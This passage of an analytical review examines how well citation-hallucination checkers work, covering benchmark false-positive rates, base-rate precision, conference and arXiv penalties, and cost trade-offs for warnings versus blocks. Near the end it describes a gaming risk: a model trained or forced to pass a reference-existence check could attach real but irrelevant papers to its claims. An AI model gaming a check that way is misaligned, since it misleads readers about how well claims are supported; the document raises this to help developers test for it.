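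CiteAnchor's advantage seems to come largely from comparing each field separately with the records it finds before deciding whether the reference is valid. When Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same records and asked for a verdict in a single step, the F1 score fell from 0.841 to 0.643. Adding more databases would not fix such errors.

### What changes the false-positive rate

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, provide the most detailed test of how checkers fail. Their benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries with 14 types of error, from placeholder authors to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The main comparison, on 1,119 of the entries, covers twelve models that answered from memory, a simple DOI lookup and several combinations of models with search tools. A selection of the results:

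| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

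Access to databases raised recall but did not reduce false alarms. GPT-5.1 tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks some real papers. In a similar set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate was about 3.4 times as high when it could call a checking tool as when it worked from memory.

The best result comes from a two-stage system in which a rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, settles the clear cases and a model investigates the rest. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its scores as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking. Nobody has shown that it would do as well on errors its developers did not anticipate.

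Factors unrelated to the references also changed the scores. Rewording the prompt changed a single model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of real entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September because the hosted service had changed.

Most of the models also wrongly flagged papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. The rates for the two Claude models, which had more recent training data, showed almost no change. These models may have been better at allowing for papers missing from their training data, or the papers may have been in that data.

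The ranking also depends on what counts as fabricated. In four of the error types, the citation gives wrong details for a real work. If flagging these citations counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater on its own ranks ahead of the two-stage system.

Even these false-positive rates may understate the rates for ordinary reference lists. Nearly all the real entries are papers from five major machine-learning conferences, and Kim and colleagues kept only those whose titles they found in at least two databases. This selection makes the labels reliable, but it excludes the reports, theses and regional journals that cause many false alarms elsewhere.

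### Tests that measure only part of accuracy

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a checker on AtomGPT, a web platform for materials science. They gave it the 100 faulty references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. The checker labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified", so its recall was 94% if a partial match counts as a flag and 66% if it does not.

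The test contained no real references, so it could not measure the false-positive rate or precision. As Neralla and colleagues acknowledge, a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Another automated checker had also already caught these references, so the test probably lacked fakes that are hard for software to detect, which would make the recall look better than it is.

The checker combines title, author and journal scores, and replaces any missing score with the title score. All six fakes it missed had titles almost identical to a real one, and in two of them the software had failed to extract any authors. A fake with a convincing title and an unreadable author list can therefore pass as verified.

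*Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026), a student pilot presented at the AAAI conference, compared exact matching, fuzzy matching and checking with a model. It reports that exact matching detected about 65% of invented citations, that fuzzy matching raised recall to about 75%, and that adding a model gave a precision of about 80%. The precision figure can't be compared with the other two, which measure recall.

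The ten-point gain from fuzzy matching also represents only about three invented citations. The pilot covered about 200 citations, or perhaps 150, since the paper also reports about 50 from each of three models. At the reported invention rates, roughly 25 to 33 of them were invented. The gain is puzzling too, because fuzzy matching accepts citations that exact matching rejects, so it should catch fewer fakes and raise fewer false alarms.

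Janse van Rensburg (2025), in *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a protocol for checking every reference against several databases. On 24 papers from the publisher PLOS, with 1,212 references, the system reportedly wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real references.

The same test verified an average of 91.7% of references, leaving about 100 unverified. The audit lists only 19 to 30 problems of all kinds, and some of these involve real publications, such as a retracted article and papers in predatory journals. At least 70 references were therefore unverified even though the audit found no fault in them. Janse van Rensburg says that the lack of access to non-English databases affected about 8% of the references and that 5% were grey literature, so most of the 70 were probably real.

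The two figures are compatible only if "unverified" does not count as a flag. If it does, and those 70 or more references are real, the false-positive rate is at least about 6%. Keeping the categories separate is good practice, but the proposed use of the system blurs the distinction by sending any thesis with more than 10% unverifiable references for human review. People also checked only a sample of the results, so the false-positive rate for all 1,212 references is unknown.

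*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that a model with web search re-examined 75 citations that a matching program had classed as hallucinated, and found that eight were real. The program's flags therefore had a precision of about 89% on text written by language models, where invented citations are common. Counting real citations as hallucinated makes hallucination rates too high, although the paper takes the result as a sign that its published rates are conservative.

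GPTZero reports that in December 2025 its checker flagged 90 of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. People confirmed at least one invented citation in 50 of those 90, which is a precision of 56% per paper. GPTZero does not report how many invented citations the checker missed in the other 210 papers, so its recall is unknown.

These figures are hard to reconcile with CiteAudit's test of GPTZero. Of the 250 papers without a confirmed invented reference, the checker flagged 40, or 16%. If each paper had 50 references and false alarms were independent, the false-positive rate would be about 0.35% per reference. In CiteAudit's real-world test, the rate was 47%, high enough for the checker to flag almost every paper. The two tests may have used different versions of the product, or Shi and colleagues may have counted milder warnings as flags.

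### Precision when fabrications are rare

Most of these tests contain a far higher share of faulty references than real documents do. Faulty references were 32% of the total in the five-tool comparison and 14% in CiteAudit's real-world set. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers from August 2025 were invented.

Suppose CiteAudit examines 10,000 such references, of which 39 are fabricated. With a recall of 95.1%, it would catch about 37 of the fabrications. With a false-positive rate of 5.2%, it would also flag about 514 of the 9,961 real references. Only 37 of its 551 flags would be correct, a precision of about 7%. The table applies the same calculation to other checkers, using the rates from the tests above.

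| Checker | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 32 | 186 | 14.5% |
| CiteAudit, as published | 37 | 514 | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 36 | 1,604 | 2.2% |
| CheckIfExist | 37 | 4,770 | 0.8% |

CheckIfExist and CiteAudit catch about the same number of fabrications, but CheckIfExist raises nine times as many false alarms. At this base rate, even a checker that caught every fabrication would need a false-positive rate of 0.39% or less for at least half of its flags to be correct.

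The same checker can be very precise on other material. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes 40,840 citations that language models produced, of which 42.9% were classed as fabricated and another 35.4% as unverifiable. With CiteAudit's published rates, precision would vary like this:

| Share of references that are fabricated | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.39% (arXiv papers) | 7% |
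| 2% | 27% |
| 13.9% (CiteAudit's own test) | 75% |
| 42.9% (raw model output) | 93% |

A student checking a chatbot's reference list and an editor checking a typical manuscript could therefore have very different experiences with the same tool.

These calculations assume that a checker catches the same share of fabrications in arXiv papers as it did in the test. That share may differ, because many of the test's faulty references were real papers with the wrong authors, whereas the 0.39% includes only references whose titles match nothing. The calculations also treat every other flag as false, although some would point to a wrong author or DOI, which an editor might be glad to correct.

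The false-positive rate may transfer even less well, because it depends on how many of the references are recent, foreign or missing from the indexes, and on whether the checker has to read them from a PDF. CheckIfExist's 48% comes from only 71 references in three documents, so its place in the table is much less certain than CiteAudit's.

Audits of real papers suggest that the calculation is roughly right. In *Testing Our Foundations*, people confirmed only 6.5% of the candidates as fabricated. This is close to CiteAudit's 7% partly by luck, because nearly half of the candidates came from manual coding of author errors, not from a failed title search. The first automated pass in İlter's second audit had a precision of only 10%, even though it wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of the real references.

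### What a sound evaluation needs

A good test would use naturally occurring errors, because the mix of errors largely determines the recall. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, models checking citations in court opinions caught nearly all of the easy errors and 74–93% of the medium ones, but as few as 37% of the hard ones, which were wrong pincites. A test designer could therefore produce almost any overall recall between these extremes by changing the proportions of easy, medium and hard errors. Artificial errors are still useful for identifying which kinds a checker misses, provided that the results are reported separately for each kind.

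The natural errors in a test should not all come from another checker's flags, because the test would then leave out any errors that checker missed, as the AtomGPT evaluation probably did. People could instead check every reference in a random selection of documents, but at a fabrication rate of 0.39%, they would have to check about 25,600 references to find 100 fabrications.

Measuring recall and the false-positive rate on separate samples is more practical. Measuring recall requires a large collection of naturally occurring fabricated references from several sources. Measuring the false-positive rate requires a random sample of ordinary references, including old, foreign and unindexed ones. The evaluator can then calculate precision for any base rate of fabrication, and confirm it by checking the references flagged in a trial on ordinary documents.

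The sample of real references has to be large because small differences in the false-positive rate matter a lot. If a checker flagged none of 71 real references, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 4%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 real references with no false alarms, or several thousand with a few false alarms.

Evaluators should also run the checker on the same papers in two forms, the PDF and the authors' source files. Comparing the results would show how many errors come from extracting the text and how many from searching and matching. HALLMARK supplies clean bibliography entries, and CiteAnchor receives each citation as separate text, so neither test includes the extraction errors that cause many false alarms in practice. A conference that accepts only PDFs needs to know the checker's accuracy on PDFs.

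The labels should come from people who did not build the checker and can't see its verdicts. CiteAudit's developers labelled both of its test sets themselves. At least two of them reviewed each citation, but they excluded any they could not agree on, which removed some of the hardest cases. Tong and colleagues also built the system they tested, CiteAnchor, but their labelling method was better because two people labelled every faulty citation separately, without using CiteAnchor.

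Label errors can noticeably change the results. When Kim and colleagues audited their benchmark, they found 27 entries in the main test that were labelled as hallucinated but cited real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged eight. Scoring against the original labels would have counted Sonnet's 19 false alarms as correct and Opus's 19 correct acceptances as errors.

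## What a flag justifies

Several conferences now reject papers that contain an invented reference. The argument for doing this automatically has three premises:

1. The flagged work does not exist.
2. A reference to a non-existent work shows that the authors did not check their paper.
3. Conferences should refuse papers that their authors did not check.

If all three are true, the conference should refuse the paper.

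### Confirming that the work does not exist

If nobody has reviewed the flag, the first premise is often false. When few references are invented, most flags are false alarms. Tay used a checker called Scholar Sidekick on 100 references from reports by two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, and one title was missing a word ("Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen").

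The usual reply is that a person should confirm each flag. Stringhini and Blackburn did this as programme chairs, using Google Scholar to check whether each flagged work existed and had correct details. They confirmed invented references in 8 of the 408 ACSAC submissions and 11 of the 298 ICWSM submissions. All eight ACSAC papers contained more than one, and the chairs rejected them.

A Google Scholar search can mislead because the site lists some invented works and lacks some real ones. Asking the authors for a copy of the work takes one email and would resolve many of the remaining cases.

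### What one invented reference shows about a paper

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, argues that unchecked model output means "we can't trust anything in the paper", as Research Information reports. Stringhini and Blackburn also treat an invented reference as a reason to distrust the rest of a paper.

When Fortune (2026) asked about the references that GPTZero had found, the NeurIPS board replied that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked for a formatted bibliography entry. That author may have read the real paper and failed only to proofread the entry, which is weak evidence of carelessness with the experiments.

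The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) holds authors responsible for their references whether a person or a model wrote them, so no one has to prove that the authors used a model. An invented reference shows only that the authors were at fault, not that their results are wrong. Nobody seems to have measured whether papers with invented references contain more errors elsewhere.

The number of invented references matters too. One in a list of 60 could be a slip. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. The publisher understandably lost confidence in the whole book.

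### Rejection or correction

The third premise is that refusing the paper is better than having the authors fix it. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asks which should be the default when a paper has at least one invented reference. Correction is possible, since 26 of the 100 references on GPTZero's NeurIPS list had been corrected in the published proceedings by the time Stringhini and Blackburn looked them up.

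They consider correction inadequate because the claim attached to the invented reference stays in the paper, and a model may have written that claim too. That is a good reason not to accept a new reference alone, but a conference could require the authors to support the claim or delete it.

Deterrence is a stronger argument for rejection. If the worst that can happen is a request for corrections, authors have little reason to check their references before they submit, and unpaid reviewers have to do it for them. A flag by itself justifies only a closer look, but one confirmed invented reference justifies holding the paper until the authors have dealt with it, and several justify rejection.

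### What conferences and publishers do

ACL's rule is stricter. During the final checks for its 2026 conference, an automated system flagged citations with possible problems, and programme chairs and senior area chairs reviewed each one. The programme chairs then rejected every accepted paper that cited non-existent works, more than 100 in total, although some authors might already have booked travel. ACL later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so correcting the references does not restore a paper's place.

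GPTZero announced that EMNLP would use its checker on every reference in every submission, and that senior programme committee members would verify the flags. A single unverifiable reference could lead to rejection. Under EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers*, every author on a rejected paper could also become ineligible to submit papers in 2026 and 2027. An author who only ran the statistics could therefore be barred because of a reference a colleague added.

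EMNLP used narrower criteria. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells a reference checker, summarises the conference's statement of 28 August. EMNLP rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors. Each had either at least one reference with a non-existent title, or at least three references in which half or more of the authors were wrong. The second criterion allows for the occasional bad database record. The authors could not enter the rejected papers in EMNLP 2026, and the organisers planned to recommend further limits for the 35 authors who had more than one paper rejected.

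EACL, the association's European conference, has adopted the same screening and similar penalties for 2027. Its policy still refers to "any unverifiable reference", which could include a real but obscure report.

ICLR, by contrast, used detectors of AI-written text to select papers for closer inspection for its 2026 conference. Because detectors raise false alarms, it acts on a flag only if an area chair or senior area chair finds concrete evidence for rejecting the paper, such as an invented reference.

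arXiv's penalty, which Dietterich announced on X in 2026, is a one-year ban. After that, the author's new submissions must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output, and Dietterich's examples include invented references and leftover remarks from a chatbot. According to The Next Web, moderators must find the evidence and a section chair must confirm it. An invented reference alone does not quite meet that standard, because the author may have copied it from elsewhere.

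Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts about the ban. Most invented references get past arXiv's moderators, so the ban will probably affect only a minority of offenders.

Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said in an interview with 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that its journals reject papers with inappropriate invented citations even after initially accepting them. If the problem is common at an institution, the editors may recommend training there. She added that current tools cannot always identify realistic fakes.

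### Wrong flags, appeals and court sanctions

Wrong flags are well documented, but there seem to be no published cases of a conference rejecting a paper because a real reference was flagged, and no figures on appeals. Such cases could easily go unnoticed because submissions are usually confidential. In GPTZero's trial on ICLR papers, automatically rejecting all 90 flagged papers would have wrongly removed up to 40 of them.

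Neither ACL's statement nor EACL's policy mentions a chance for authors to respond before the decision. American federal courts must give lawyers that chance before imposing sanctions under Rule 11, the rule on improper filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to file copies of decisions that nobody could find, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had made up. After a hearing, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The case shows that a copy from the author does not always prove that a source exists, so an editor may need to trace the copy to a publisher or library.

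Penalties for invented citations can go beyond fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not enough of a deterrent, so the judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

### A warning, a queue or a block

The same check can warn a writer, send a reference to a human reviewer or block a document automatically. The best setting differs because the cost of a false alarm differs. Suppose that 10,000 references include 40 invented ones, close to the estimated rate for arXiv, and that a hypothetical checker has three settings:

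| Setting | Invented references flagged | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 38 | 400 |
| Middle | 32 | 100 |
| Strict | 20 | 1 |

Suppose also that each invented reference that gets through wastes 200 minutes of other people's time. A writer needs 2 minutes to look up a flagged reference, a reviewer needs 10 minutes, and each wrongly blocked paper costs its authors 100 hours. If writers and reviewers always reach the right answer, and each false alarm is in a different paper, the total costs in hours are:

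| Setting | Warning to the writer | Queue for a reviewer | Automatic block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 21 | 80 | 40,007 |
| Middle | 31 | 49 | 10,027 |
| Strict | 67 | 70 | 167 |
| No checker | 133 | 133 | 133 |

The sensitive setting is best for warnings and the middle one for a queue. For automatic blocking, even the strict setting is worse than having no checker, although 20 of its 21 flags are correct.

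The same result follows from a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged reference is invented, *L* the cost of letting an invented one through, *k* the cost of looking one up, and *W* the cost of wrongly blocking a paper. A lookup is worthwhile if

*p* > *k* / *L*,

and a block is worthwhile if

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

With the costs above, *p* must exceed 1% to justify a warning, 5% to justify a place in a reviewer's queue and about 97% to justify a block. The strict setting reaches only 95%, so its flags justify a warning or a review but not a block.

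The result for blocking depends heavily on *L*. Anyone who thinks that an invented reference discredits a whole paper would set it higher. At 600 minutes, the threshold falls to 91%, and the total loss is 400 hours with no checker, 300 with a strict automatic block, and 102 with human review at the middle setting. The example also counts no loss from blocking a paper that does contain an invented reference, even if its research is sound.

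Running the software costs very little by comparison. If these references came from 200 papers, checking them would cost $8 at the rate Russinovich and colleagues report for RefChecker. Human review may also be cheaper than in the example, since Stringhini and Blackburn sorted through Hallucinator's 172 flags on NeurIPS papers in "a matter of minutes".

An organiser can also use two thresholds. NeurIPS (2026) did this in its position paper track, with a detector of AI-written text instead of a citation checker. It decided to reject 178 submissions outright and, for another 123, to ask the authors for evidence of substantial human work. An organiser using a citation checker could similarly send the clearest cases to the chairs and ask the authors about the rest.

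Warnings work best before submission, when errors are easiest to correct. Hallucinator can read an author's bibliography file without the PDF.

### Checks inside the generating system

A system that writes text can also run the check before anyone sees the result. Tay describes one design, which academic search tools such as Undermind and Consensus appear to use in some form:

1. Software retrieves records from an index such as OpenAlex and gives each one a label.
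2. The model drafts an answer and puts the labels after its claims.
3. A script compares every label with the retrieved records. If one does not match, the model has to write the answer again.
4. If all the labels match, the script replaces them with references and links.

The script fills in the titles and authors, so the model has no opportunity to invent them. Errors in the index still get through.

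The results are encouraging, although the tests are small. None of the 100 references in Tay's test was invented, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Tay also cites a 2024 study by Aljamaan and colleagues, which found essentially no fabricated references from the search tools Elicit and SciSpace. Just asking a model to double-check its work is less reliable. In Stringhini and Blackburn's trial, doing so reduced Claude's invented references from three to one, but Codex's stayed at six.

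In the test by Rao and colleagues, access to a link checker removed most of the dead links that general-purpose models gave, but that does not show whether the replacement pages supported the text. Aljamaan and colleagues found that Elicit and SciSpace sometimes returned real papers that were irrelevant to the request.

An existence check may even encourage irrelevant citations. Suppose a model supports ten sentences with invented references. If the system makes the model try again until every reference passes, the model can attach a real but irrelevant paper to each sentence. The check then reports no errors, although the sentences are no better supported. A reader could have exposed the invented references with a quick search, but now has to read ten papers.

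Training could make a model habitually cite real papers that don't support its claims. If developers reward the model whenever its references resolve, an irrelevant paper gets the same reward as a relevant one. Nobody seems to have published how large this effect is. A developer could test for it by measuring the share of claims that are supported, as well as the share of references that are real, before and after adding the check to training.

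The system should also let the model delete a claim or state that it found no source. The next step could be to check whether the cited work supports the claim. Tay mentions SemanticCite, a tool that uses the work's full text to classify a claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain.

Stringhini and Blackburn acknowledge that a model could use Hallucinator to make sure its references exist. They would still prefer this to invented references, because a reader or a support check can at least compare a real paper with the claim.
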